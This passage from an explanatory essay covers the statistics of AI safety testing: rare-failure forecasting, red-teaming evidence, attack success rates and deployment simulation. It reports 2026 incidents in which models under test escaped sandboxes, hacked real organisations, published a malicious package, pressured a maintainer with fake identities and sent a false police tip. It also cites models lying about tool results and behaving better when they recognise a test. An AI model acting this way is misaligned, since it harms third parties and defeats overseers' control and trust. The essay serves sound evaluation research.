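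Littlewood and Strigini wanted to know whether anyone could show that a piece of software met such a limit. They imagine a tester who starts with no idea of the failure rate and watches the software run for t₀ hours without a failure. The probability that it then runs for another t hours without failing is:

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the software has an even chance of lasting another 1,000 and a 10% chance of lasting another 9,000. An even chance of lasting a billion hours requires first observing a billion hours without a failure, which would take a single computer about 114,000 years.

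The tester can do better by starting with reasons to trust the software, but those reasons have to be very strong. In one of Littlewood and Strigini's examples, the tester wants to claim a 50% chance that the software will run for a million hours without failing, but can test it for only 1,000 hours. The tester has to believe almost the whole claim before the test begins, so the test adds very little.

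They examined the possible sources of such a belief and found each weaker than people assumed. If a company's method has produced n good systems out of n, and nothing else is known about the method, the chance that the next system is also good is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes, the next system still has an 8% chance of falling short. Having several teams write the same program independently helps less than one would hope, because the teams tend to make mistakes on the same difficult inputs. A mathematical proof covers a description of the software and its surroundings, and that description may be wrong. Combining all of this evidence raises confidence, but in their view not nearly enough to justify the belief.

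Developers also cannot simply test, repair and test again. The faults that cause frequent failures show up first, so later repairs remove rarer faults and achieve less. In one command and control system, developers increased the total running time almost twelvefold, but the average time between failures grew less than fourfold. A repair can also introduce a new fault, and developers need another long run without failures to rule that out. The same applies to a language model that its developer updates every few months.

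With driverless cars there is at least a human record to compare against. In 2013, American roads saw 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research organisation RAND, calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they were no worse. If C is the required confidence and R is the chance of getting through a mile without a death, the number of miles is:

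n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R)

With C at 95%, this is the rule of three again, and it requires 275 million miles without a death. A test fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. To estimate a death rate to within 20%, researchers would have to observe about 96 deaths, which at the human rate would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet. Companies can cover such distances once thousands of their cars carry passengers, but by then a regulator has already allowed the cars on the road.

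As with Kaur's test suites, it is feasible to test for the common harms. Americans reported 77 injuries per 100 million miles, so about 4 million miles without an injury would be enough to show that a car matches that rate. Even good cars will be involved in some injuries, so a real test would need to be longer.

The figure of 275 million miles does not account for what the developer knew before the road test. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2020) includes that knowledge in the calculation. Suppose that engineers are already 90% confident that a car is at least 100 times safer than a human driver, perhaps because it has a simple backup system that they can check thoroughly. To avoid overstating the car's safety, Zhao and colleagues assign the remaining 10% probability to a death rate just above the human one, which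 is the hardest to rule out by testing. The engineers then need 69 million miles without a death to be 95% confident that the car is at least as safe as a human. If they start out only 10% confident that it is 100 times safer, they need 476 million.

The difference comes from how far the test has to shift each engineer's odds, which is the likelihood ratio. Being 95% confident means odds of 19 to 1. An engineer who starts at 9 to 1 needs the test to improve the odds by a factor of only about 2, while one who starts at 1 to 9 needs a factor of 171. Prior evidence can therefore cut the driving to a quarter of Kalra and Paddock's figure, but only if the initial 90% confidence is justified, which the road test can't show. Driving the remaining 69 million miles would still take the fleet of 100 cars about three years.

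### Estimating failures that nobody has seen

A tester can ask a language model the same question thousands of times at little cost, and with access to the model's internals can often calculate the probability of a given answer directly. Aircraft and cars mostly don't allow this. Two refused requests may look alike in a test report even though one would succeed about once in a hundred attempts and the other about once in a billion.

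Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use this extra information to predict failures too rare to appear in the test. A query's elicitation probability, p, is the chance that it produces the unwanted behaviour. They convert each p into a score, −ln(−ln p), then take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line relating each score to the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high. Extending the line to a share of one in a million gives the score to expect from the worst of a million queries. The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with extremes such as record floods. Under fairly general conditions, the largest values in a sample follow one of three distributions, and Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel distribution.

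For example, suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries the tenth worst has an elicitation probability of one in a million (10^−6) and the worst has one in 100,000 (10^−5). The test would almost certainly produce no failures. Moving from the worst 1 in 100 queries to the worst 1 in 1,000 multiplies the exponent by 5/6, from −6 to −5. If the line holds, each tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies it by 5/6 again. The exponent is then about −4.2 for the worst of 10,000 queries and about −3.5 for the worst of 100,000, which means that the worst of 100,000 queries should elicit a failure about once in 3,000 attempts.

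Small chances add up across users, as they do across the messages in a long conversation. If 100,000 people each send a query with a one in 100,000 chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 63%.

Jones and colleagues tried this on Claude models, using queries that another model had written to extract instructions for making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used tests of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000. The forecasts were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores.

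A factor of ten in either direction is a wide range, but a pass-or-fail test of 900 queries with no failures could only have shown that the average harm rate was below about 0.3%. Most of the forecasts were for the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, which takes little compute to calculate but is much lower than the probability of getting any harmful answer at all. In a smaller experiment with real sampled answers, the forecasts were right 75% of the time about whether the worst query would succeed on more than half of its attempts.

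Angell and colleagues use importance sampling to estimate the probability of any harmful answer without huge numbers of samples. They alter the model's internal activity so that it gives harmful answers much more often, then correct for the alteration. If a harmful answer is 1,000 times as likely from the altered model as from the original, it counts as a thousandth of a failure. With about 500 samples, they could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000. Repeatedly sampling the original model would take 10 to 20 times as many.

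Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, retrained the model to produce the rare event and applied the same correction. On two small models, they estimated the probabilities of events as rare as one in a billion. For the rarest events on the smaller model, 95% of the estimates were, on average, within a factor of about 16 of the true probability.

Both methods require access to the model's weights, so an outside tester can't use them on a model that runs only on a company's servers. The estimate can also be badly wrong if the altered model and the original tend to fail in different ways, because the samples then contain few of the original's typical failures.

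A bigger limitation is that importance sampling of this kind gives the chance of a failure for a particular prompt, while a harm rate in use also depends on which prompts people send. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, estimate a rate across many prompts without access to the model's internals. They use a series of increasingly severe thresholds, so that if a tenth of prompts cross the first, a tenth of those cross the second and a tenth of those cross the third, the overall rate is one in 1,000. With as few as 200 queries, they estimated how often models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, produce extremely long answers. But a mathematical procedure generates their prompts, and they warn against reading the results as rates in real use.

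The forecast by Jones and colleagues assumes that test queries come from the same population as queries in use. They checked the forecast only for deployments up to 1,000 times larger than the test, but a popular model may receive billions of queries a day.

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, show how the forecast can fail. Suppose one prompt in a hundred million is of a kind that makes a model comply when it should refuse. A test of a million prompts would probably contain none of this kind, while ten billion prompts in use would contain about a hundred. The line through the ten highest scores describes ordinary prompts. If the model's behaviour on those is unrelated to its behaviour on the rare kind, no method of drawing the line will fix the forecast.

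They also tried the forecast on real users' prompts that a public dataset marks as toxic, scoring each by the chance that the model's reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models. An offensive first word is a mild harm, and the test sets were small, but such a consistent underestimate is worrying in a method meant to warn of danger.

To fix this, Schwarzer and Niekum train the model so that its worst results do fall on the line. In a game where the model had to keep a password secret, this reduced the forecast's squared error by a factor of about 60 and made leaks much rarer. On the toxic prompts, a gentler version of the training reduced the squared error by a factor of about 3. Training towards a score can make the score misleading, as with Anthropic's honeypots, so Schwarzer and Niekum recommend checking the model afterwards with other measurements.

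None of these forecasts allow for attackers who study a model's refusals and change their queries in response. These attackers look for the kinds of prompt that an earlier sample is least likely to contain.

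## What does red-teaming add, and what does it mean when it finds nothing?

A red team tries to find such prompts before attackers do, by adapting its attempts in the same way. In the experiment by Angell and colleagues, trying each of the 25 rewrites of the question about xenophobia a few times would probably have produced a harmful answer from Phi-4 within a couple of hundred attempts, compared with about a million if the original wording were simply repeated.

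*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the term "red-teaming" to a war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, in which blue pieces stood for Prussian forces and red pieces for the enemy. Computer security specialists later borrowed the idea, and AI companies borrowed it from them.

### How an exercise runs

Suppose a company hires a red team to attack its assistant for patients. They first agree on a threat model, which describes who might attack the system, what those people want and what they can do. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) divides a threat model into a rule for what counts as success, the range of attackers' goals, and the conditions attackers work under. Here the goal might be to obtain another patient's records. The team would work from an ordinary patient's account and succeed if the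 assistant revealed any true detail from those records. If the company and the team don't write down the rule for success first, they may argue afterwards about whether the name of a hospital ward counted as a leak.

The company then decides how much access and time to give the red team. A team that can read the assistant's standing instructions, or switch off its filters, will find more failures than a team with only the public website. Extra access therefore makes it more convincing when the team finds nothing. But patients may be unable to trigger a failure that the team found with the filters off, so the report has to state which filters were on.

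Human red-teamers try an idea, read the reply and follow up whatever looks promising. Programs can reword thousands of requests, or have a second model write attacks and improve them. Majumdar and colleagues cite research showing that most red-teaming is in English and that most company red-teamers have little training in law, ethics or other cultures. Such a team could easily miss an assistant that gives dangerous advice in Bengali.

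A judge, either a person or another model, decides whether each reply meets the rule. The team then tries to reproduce every apparent success from a fresh conversation, preferably with a different person typing. This step catches mistakes, such as a "leaked" record that the assistant made up. It also shows how reliably an attack works. If an attack succeeds in 3 of 20 repeats, the 95% confidence interval for its true success rate is about 3% to 38%. Even an attack with a low success rate is likely to work if repeated often enough. One that works 5% of the time has a 92% chance of working at least once in 50 attempts.

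After that, the company repairs the assistant. Majumdar and colleagues want the company to log each finding, rank the findings by risk, fix what it can and check that the fixes cause no new problems. Without this, they think, the exercise is only a performance. Repeating the original attack can show that the repair stops that attack, but the company may have achieved this by training the assistant to refuse a few particular phrasings. The team therefore has to try new attacks on the repaired version. Someone should also check that the assistant hasn't started refusing every question about medical records.

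Majumdar and colleagues argue that AI companies have reduced red-teaming to a hunt for faults in finished models. They want it to start before anyone builds anything, with the question of whether the problem needs AI at all, and to continue until the company retires the system. They make six recommendations:

- examine the model, its tools and its users as one system
- combine red-teaming with ordinary testing
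- set up shared channels for reporting flaws, because one flaw often affects many products
- pass findings back and forth between the people who attack the model and those who examine the organisation around it
- include failures that arise only when several AI agents interact
- keep watching for changes in behaviour after release

They offer no experiment in which a broad exercise found more than a narrow one, and they concede that methods from computer security may not transfer well to systems whose output varies by chance. But the patient study by Bean and colleagues partly supports them, because much of what went wrong in it arose in the interaction between the person and the model, and a team that attacked only the model would have missed it.

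### What a clean campaign is worth

A reproduced failure proves that the system can fail in that way, in the configuration tested. Chouldechova and colleagues call this use of red-teaming an "existence proof". If a team obtains patient records in 12 of 200 attempts, the result does not show that 6% of conversations leak records, because the team chose inputs it thought likely to work.

A null result is harder to interpret. The assistant may be robust, or the team may have been unskilled, rushed or looking in the wrong place. Kaur measures its worth with two numbers. The detection rate q1 is the probability that a campaign finds a failure of the agreed kind if the system is unsafe, and q0 is the same probability if the system is acceptable. The likelihood ratio of a clean campaign is then (1 − q1)/(1 − q0). To express this as an amount of evidence, Kaur takes the logarithm to base 2:

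evidence from one clean campaign = |log2((1 − q1)/(1 − q0))| bits

One bit halves the odds that the system is unsafe, and two bits quarter them.

Suppose a red team finds a failure in 90% of unsafe systems and 10% of acceptable ones. If it finds nothing, the likelihood ratio of unsafe to acceptable is 0.1/0.9, or one ninth, which is 3.17 bits of evidence that the system is acceptable. Now suppose a tester uses a fixed list of prompts instead, and the harm rate is 0.1% if the system is unsafe and 0.05% if it is acceptable. The tester would need about 4,400 prompts with no harmful response to get the same amount of evidence.

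Suppose instead that the team still finds a failure in 90% of unsafe systems but also in 85% of acceptable ones, perhaps because it defines failure so loosely that almost any chatbot fails. The chance of a clean campaign is then 10% for an unsafe system and 15% for an acceptable one. That ratio of two thirds means a clean campaign provides only about 0.58 bits of evidence. A clean result from the earlier team, which is equally good at breaking unsafe systems, provides more than five times as much.

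The table shows how each result changes an initial 50% probability that the system is unsafe. The last row adds a hurried team that misses most faults but rarely raises a false alarm. All the rates are hypothetical.

| Team | q1 | q0 | Bits from a clean campaign | Probability unsafe if nothing found | Probability unsafe if failure found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled, strict rule | 0.90 | 0.10 | 3.17 | 10% | 90% |
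| Skilled, loose rule | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.58 | 40% | 51% |
| Hurried, strict rule | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.29 | 45% | 91% |

The hurried team's results are lopsided, as people usually expect of red-teaming. A failure raises the probability from 50% to 91%, while a clean campaign lowers it only to 45%. For the skilled team with the strict rule, the two results are equally strong evidence. So a null result from a red team is not always weak, but it is weak when the team would probably have missed the fault or would probably have found something in an acceptable system as well.

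Kaur also relates the evidence to how bad a mistake would be. If a regulator starts from even odds and considers an unsafe release 100 times as bad as a needless delay, it needs a likelihood ratio of 1/100 or lower. Under the strict rule, two clean campaigns by the skilled team give 1/81, which is slightly too high, and three give 1/729. Under the loose rule, the regulator would need twelve clean campaigns.

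### One campaign, one trial

These figures count each campaign as one trial, even if an expert sends a hundred messages and chooses each based on the last reply. If the expert is wrong about where the assistant is weak, all hundred messages may probe the wrong place. Kaur considers counting the messages as a hundred trials the most likely way for testers to misuse the formula in their own favour.

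A second trial requires someone to start again without access to the earlier attempts. Even then, the campaigns may share a blind spot. Suppose that one unsafe system in ten has a fault that no team with the usual tools and training can find, such as one that appears only in a language none of them speaks. However many of these teams find nothing, the odds that the system is unsafe can't fall by more than a factor of ten. If the campaigns were independent, and each had a 0.9 chance of finding nothing in a safe system and a 0.1 chance in an unsafe one, five that found nothing would divide the odds by 59,049. A company that wants more evidence from a sixth campaign should probably hire different people, even if they are somewhat less skilled.

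To estimate q1, testers need positive controls, which are systems known to have the fault. A developer could train several versions of the assistant to leak records under certain conditions, mix them with ordinary versions and count how many the red team catches. Kaur writes that laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report how often their testers catch them, and that nobody can weigh a null result without this rate.

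A few controls give only a rough estimate of the detection rate. If the team catches nine of ten faulty versions, its true detection rate could be as low as 56%. With a false-alarm rate (q0) of 0.1, a clean campaign would then provide about 1 bit of evidence instead of 3.17. The false-alarm rate is even harder to measure, because testers need systems they already know to be acceptable. If they can only establish an upper limit for q0, Kaur recommends using it, which gives the lowest value the evidence could have.

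A fault planted in a control system may also be easier to find than one that arises by accident. If the real system behaves better when it recognises a test, while the control does not, the detection rate measured on the control will overstate the red team's chance of finding a fault in the real system.

### Why attack success rates are hard to compare

Red teams often report an attack success rate, and companies cite these rates to show that a new model is safer than an old one or a competitor's. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that such comparisons are often unsound. The rate is the share of attack goals the attacker achieved, so it depends on how many attempts the attacker made at each goal.

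In one published study, a new attack method succeeded 89% of the time against a version of Llama 2, compared with 31% for an established method. For the new method, the researchers generated 392 answers to each request, eight at each of 49 model settings, and scored only the answer that a program rated most harmful. For the established method, they refined each request over 500 steps but generated only one answer at the end. If a single answer has a 1% chance of being harmful, at least one of 392 will be harmful 98% of the time. The study therefore couldn't show which method was better.

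Chouldechova and colleagues repeated part of the experiment. With one answer per request, the success rate stayed near 20% under almost all settings, but when they counted a success if any of 49 answers was harmful, the rate rose as the settings made the model's answers more random. In another test, they used no special method and sent each of 160 requests to Llama 2 7B 50 times, with the randomness turned up. They got at least one harmful answer for 83% of the requests. In an earlier study of 17 attack methods, the best one had reached 88% on this model and many stayed below 60%. The two studies used different judges, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but anyone who presents a sophisticated attack should first show that it works better than sending the plain request 50 times.

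The requests may not be harmful. The 160 requests came from that earlier study, which sorted them by the type of rule they were supposed to break. One asked for tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues reviewed the ten requests in the political activity category and judged that answering would clearly break OpenAI's policy in one case, might break it in seven and would be allowed in two. A model that helpfully answered all ten would get the worst possible score.

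Errors by the judge can also create differences between systems that are equally safe. If a is the true share of harmful answers, the judge will on average report:

measured rate = (share of harmful answers caught) × a + (share of harmless answers wrongly flagged) × (1 − a)

A judge can produce different measured rates for two systems that both give harmful answers half of the time. If it catches 90% of the first system's harmful answers and wrongly flags 30% of its harmless ones, the measured rate is 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 60%. If it catches 76% and wrongly flags 16% on the second system, the measured rate is 46%. The judge is right 80% of the time on both systems, so its overall accuracy would not reveal this difference in its errors. In a similar real case, two automated judges often marked Claude 2.1's unusual but safe way of responding as harmful, though they rarely made this mistake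 with other models.

Chouldechova and colleagues recommend that testers define what they are measuring, compare only like with like, check that the requests are harmful, and report the judge's errors separately for each system and attack method. Most of their examples involve old models, but the arithmetic also applies to new ones. Kaur adds that even a perfectly measured success rate on an unsafe system would give only q1. Without q0, a reader can't tell the strict team in the table from the loose one.

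### When a low score means inability

Companies also test whether a model has dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer networks. A company hopes for a low score on these tests, but an unskilled tester can get a low score even from a model that has the ability. Testers' efforts to bring out an ability are called elicitation. These include writing better prompts, providing tools, giving the model more computing time to work on an answer, and training it further on similar tasks.

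*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) recommends that testers aim for the score a motivated bad actor could get with comparable effort. If testers do less, someone may discover a better technique after release, when the model is already in wide use without adequate safeguards. But testers can always raise a score a little further, so there is no natural stopping point. The paper describes exceeding an attacker's effort as probably too conservative, and leaves open how much effort is appropriate.

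A low score therefore supports a claim that a model lacks an ability only up to the level of effort the testers put in. If skilled testers spend a month with good tools and the model solves only 2 of 40 hacking tasks, a company can reasonably claim that a less skilled person with less time would not get much further with it. It can't claim the same about a government agency, or about someone who uses a technique that appears next year.

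*Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) roughly estimates how much elicitation can matter. It starts from a score of 80.8% on a software-repair benchmark and uses published results to estimate what share of the score would remain with less support. A system without its full scaffold kept about 53% of the score, and one without tools kept about 69%. These comparisons also involved switching to a different, usually weaker model, so they probably overstate the effect of the scaffold and tools.

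Small losses also compound. If testers fall short on nine aspects of a test and each shortfall cuts the remaining score by a tenth, the final score is 0.9^9, or about 39%, of the original. But Gringras and Salahshoor point out that the aspects interact, and strength in one can make up for weakness in another.

The experiment with 50 repeats comes closer to a direct measurement, because the model and the requests stayed the same. One attempt per request produced harmful answers to 31% of the requests in the earlier study, compared with 83% in the experiment with 50 attempts. The judges and settings also differed, so the whole gap can't be attributed to the number of attempts. Still, an attacker can make 50 attempts without any skill, and a tester who asks only once might report a fairly low rate.

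Readers of published tests often can't tell how hard the testers tried. Gringras and Salahshoor reviewed research papers from 2022 to April 2026 that tested language models. Among the papers on models with an optional reasoning mode, which lets a model work through a problem before answering, only 21.2% stated whether the mode was on. The form of the test can also affect the score. Gringras found that removing the answer options from multiple-choice questions changed models' safety scores, and thinks the most urgent next step is to check for the same effect in tests of dangerous knowledge, since a multiple-choice score could misrepresent what a model knows about weapons.

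### When the test does the harm

To find out the most a model can do, testers often switch off its safeguards and give it tools. In 2026 this led to several tests in which models attacked real organisations.

In July, OpenAI was testing how well its models could carry out complex cyberattacks. It had removed the filters that normally block such activity and had closed off the test environment except for a route through which models could install software. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how the models got out of this environment, reached the internet and broke into parts of the company's own research systems and those of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and data, to look for the solutions to the test. A score obtained with stolen solutions would not have measured how well the models could do the set tasks, but the break-in was strong evidence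 that they could carry out complex cyberattacks.

The news prompted Anthropic to search records of 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of those runs, Claude models had gained access to the systems of three real organisations. The models were trying to retrieve a piece of hidden information from a fictional company's network. They were told that they had no internet access, but they did, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the firm that ran the test environment.

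In four of the runs, the fictional company had the same name as a real website. Claude Opus 4.7 broke into the real company's systems and reached a database with several hundred rows. The model's written reasoning shows that it recognised at some point that the company was real, but it carried on. In another run, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in a public software library, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it within about an hour. In the remaining run, an experimental model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one, then stopped after concluding that the target was real.

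SecurityWeek reports that the July search missed a separate batch of records, which Anthropic came across in August while gathering material for an outside investigator. Those records showed a fourth break-in, from January. Anyone relying on the July search would have believed there were only three.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) deliberately gave models internet access to measure what they could do under the conditions a capable human attacker would have, according to its *Incident Report*. In 10 of 122 runs of a hacking exercise, models took 19 actions against real people and organisations, 17 of them by Mythos 5. In the most serious case, a model tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and created fake identities to press the person in charge to accept it, but that person refused. The institute found no evidence of real-world harm.

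These incidents also show that the behaviour is possible, but AISI can't say from them how likely it is in other conditions. The 10 runs don't mean that the models behave this way 8% of the time, because most of the actions came from one sustained effort by a single agent, the usual safeguards were off, and in some runs an error in the instructions made it look impossible to complete the task without breaking the rules.

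In July, Anthropic described its three incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models' behaviour. But Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published at the end of August, attributes them both to poor operational security and to two faults in the models, which interpreted evidence in ways that let them carry on and were willing to do harm to complete a narrow task.

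Anthropic now asks outside testers who use its unreleased models with reduced safeguards to seal the test environment by default, check before each test that it is sealed, and confirm that the task can be solved. Instructions to the model must state limits as orders ("You should not access the internet") rather than descriptions ("You do not have internet access"), because a description may turn out to be false. A monitor must watch each run and stop it if the model goes out of bounds. According to a commentary in SC Media, testers should also keep a dated record of each run's configuration, so that customers can check whether their tests ran in an environment later found to be faulty.

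These rules covered tests of hacking, but the problem was wider. On 9 October, Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations after finding that models had done unintended things on ordinary websites, some of them run by US government agencies. According to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, in July one model sent the Philadelphia police an invented tip about a homicide, and Anthropic discovered this only in late September. Another model submitted a real government form after the practice copy failed to load or the model accidentally closed it.

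The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards* reports that the suspension will last until Anthropic can show that its safeguards and monitoring are reliable. In the company's tests, its new blocking tools stopped every reported case. This is encouraging but limited evidence, because Anthropic already knew about those cases and the next one may look different.

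Safer tests may also be less informative. Anthropic has moved some of its tests offline, and a good copy of the police form would have revealed the invented tip without sending it to anyone. But a copy can't reproduce the whole internet, and a model that can't download a tool or look up a technique may fail at a task it would complete once deployed. The detection rate q1 then falls, and a clean result is weaker evidence. AISI is trying to limit this loss by building finer controls on what its test systems can reach, and it will now require testers to justify any internet access instead of granting it by default.

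## Can tests before release predict how often a system will fail in use?

Distribution shift is a difference between the cases used to test a system and those it meets in use, as when a system tested in a sealed environment is released onto the open internet. Because of this shift, even a perfect score on a very large test can be a poor guide to how often the system will fail.

Suppose an assistant for patients gives dangerous advice whenever someone writes in Portuguese, and never otherwise. Testers send it 100,000 questions in English and find no failures, so by the rule of three they put the harm rate below 0.003%. A clinic in Lisbon then installs it, and nearly every answer is dangerous. The testers' calculation was correct only for questions in English. Kaur argues more generally that finding no failures in a test puts no upper limit on the harm rate in use if the system fails only on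 cases that the test almost never samples and users almost always bring.

Setting a limit on the harm rate in use requires an assumption that links the test cases to the cases in use. For example, a developer might assume that no kind of case is more than k times as common in use as in the test. The harm rate in use is then at most k times the harm rate in the test. If k is 10, then after a test of 520 prompts with no harm found, the upper limit on the harm rate in use is 5.7% instead of 0.57%. In the Lisbon example no value of k would work, because the test contained no Portuguese. The test results can't show whether the assumption is true, so the developer needs other evidence for it.

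Kaur's comparison of benchmark prompts with ordinary chats suggests that developers shouldn't assume test results predict failures in use. Kaur first measured similarity by shared words and phrases, on a scale where identical texts score 1. The prompts of the two benchmarks had an average similarity of 0.18 to one another and 0.057 to the real queries. A neural network that compares texts by meaning gave almost the same figures, 0.19 and 0.055. Part of this gap is unsurprising, since people ask chatbots about so many subjects that their queries will only weakly resemble any narrow set of prompts. Real attacks may be much closer to the benchmarks, but Kaur knows of no large public collection of them to compare, and thinks that building one matters more than enlarging the existing benchmarks.

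### A sepsis alarm in new hospitals

Hospitals faced this problem before language models became common. Epic Systems, which sells patient-record software to American hospitals, built a model to warn staff when a patient may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic reported an "area under the curve" of 76% to 83%. This is the chance that the model gives a higher risk score to a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis than to a randomly chosen patient who doesn't. Random guessing would score 50%.

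By 2021 hundreds of hospitals were using the model. That year, researchers at the University of Michigan published a test of it on about 38,000 stays in their own hospital, where it scored 63%. The model raised an alert in 18% of stays and still missed two-thirds of the sepsis cases. Only 12% of its alerts were correct, so staff would have had to examine about eight patients to find one with sepsis.

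Different patients may not explain the whole drop, because Epic and the Michigan team also measured different things. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic counted the cases that hospitals billed as sepsis and dated the onset to when a clinician intervened. A warning could therefore count as a correct prediction even if a doctor had already noticed the sepsis. The Michigan team used a clinical definition and left out warnings that came after treatment had begun. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that its definition was not the one that matters to patients.

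A later study, *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026), held the definition constant and followed 227,091 hospital visits at four American health systems. Epic's original model scored 65% at one system and 84% at another, so the hospital does make a large difference. A second version, which each health system first tuned on its own past patients, scored 82% to 92%. Epic had reported 83% to 86% for this version, a reasonable forecast.

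Even so, no single alert threshold would have suited all four health systems. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, one had to send alerts at a risk score of 14, while another could wait until 37. At the second system's threshold, the first would have missed many more patients with sepsis.

The patients at a single hospital can also change. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) counted alerts from the original model around the arrival of COVID-19. The share of patients who set off an alert on a given day rose from 9% three weeks before the first case to 21% three weeks after it. The University of Michigan switched the alerts off at about that time because nurses reported too many. The study didn't measure whether the alerts were right. Hospitals had cancelled planned operations, so the remaining patients were sicker, and some of the extra alerts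 may have been justified.

### Replaying real conversations

A company that already runs a chatbot can build the link between test and use directly, by taking its test cases from recent use. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe how OpenAI does this:

1. Take a random sample of users' messages from recent conversations with the current model. Keep each conversation up to that message and delete the rest.
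2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Run an automated audit of these replies to look for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has seen before.
4. Write grading instructions for each kind of misbehaviour and fix them. A language model then grades the replies, and the share it flags is the forecast.
5. After release, apply the same grading to real conversations with the new model, and compare the result with the forecast.

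The researchers analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, covering four models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4. All the conversations came from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, and the sample excluded business accounts and conversations with attached files. Of the 20 categories the researchers tracked, eleven were forbidden or sensitive content, such as sexual material or help with violence, and nine were mostly forms of dishonesty, such as lying about what a tool had returned.

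The table shows some of the better and worse forecasts for GPT-5.4, in flagged replies per 100,000.

| Category | Previous model in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
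| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the median forecast across GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 was off by a factor of 1.5. If the true rate is 10 in 100,000, a typical forecast would be 15 or about 7. The forecasts also had a correlation of 0.91 with the actual rates on a logarithmic scale, but a forecaster who knew only that some categories are always much more common than others would also get a high correlation.

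### Better than what?

OpenAI's usual safety tests consist of hard prompts taken from real conversations in which earlier models misbehaved. OpenAI warns in its report on GPT-5.6 that error rates on these prompts don't represent those in average traffic. The test results might still show whether a new model will fail more or less often in use than the last one.

Williams and colleagues compared the two methods on nine content categories over three releases. In 13 of these 27 cases, the failure rate in use changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation predicted the direction of the change correctly in 12 of the 13 (92%), and the hard prompts in 7 (54%). The sample is small and the same categories recur across releases, but the simulation was right in all five cases where the methods differed. Three of those five concerned extremism, where no model had failed on any of the hard prompts,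 so the scores were tied at zero while the rate in use rose or fell by factors of 2.5 to 18. Over all 27 cases, the simulation was right 20 times and the hard prompts 16 times.

The other alternative costs nothing: assume that the new model will misbehave exactly as often as the last one. To compare this with the simulation, the researchers scored each forecast by how surprising it made the actual result. If a forecast rate is p, and graders flag K of N replies, the score is:

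surprise = −(K ln p + (N − K) ln(1 − p)) / N

The simulation did better in 11 of the 20 categories for GPT-5.4, but its average score, where lower is better, was slightly worse. The test for an advantage gave a p-value of 0.66, meaning that if the two methods were equally good, chance would produce a result at least this favourable to the simulation about two times in three. Common behaviours dominate this kind of average because they supply most of the flagged replies. The simulation gained a lot on lying about tools, where it correctly predicted a threefold rise, but lost about as much on fabricated facts. Its failure on calculator hacking made its average worse overall.

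The simulation predicted the new rates more accurately than the previous rates did in eight of the 11 categories whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and in three of the other nine. OpenAI argues that the large changes matter most, which is fair, since a company mainly wants a warning when something is about to get worse. But nobody knows before release which categories will change, so a company that sees a forecast of a large increase has to decide whether to believe it. Restricting the comparison to large changes that happened leaves out the false alarms.

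The researchers report that they registered two sets of GPT-5.4 forecasts, the first on 6 March 2026, before the release. They then made the simulator more realistic and registered the second set on 20 April, after the release but before anyone on the team had seen the results. After seeing the results, they found two mistakes, each of which had made one of the alternatives look worse than it was. Correcting these raised the April forecasts' p-value from 0.20 to 0.66 against last time's rates, and from 0.006 to 0.047 against the hard prompts. For the March forecasts, the p-values were 0.64 and 0.13. So the only forecasts that existed when OpenAI had to decide on the release did not clearly beat either alternative.

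### Where the errors come from

In calculator hacking, a model uses the web browser as a calculator but behaves as though it had run a search. OpenAI's simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times the prediction.

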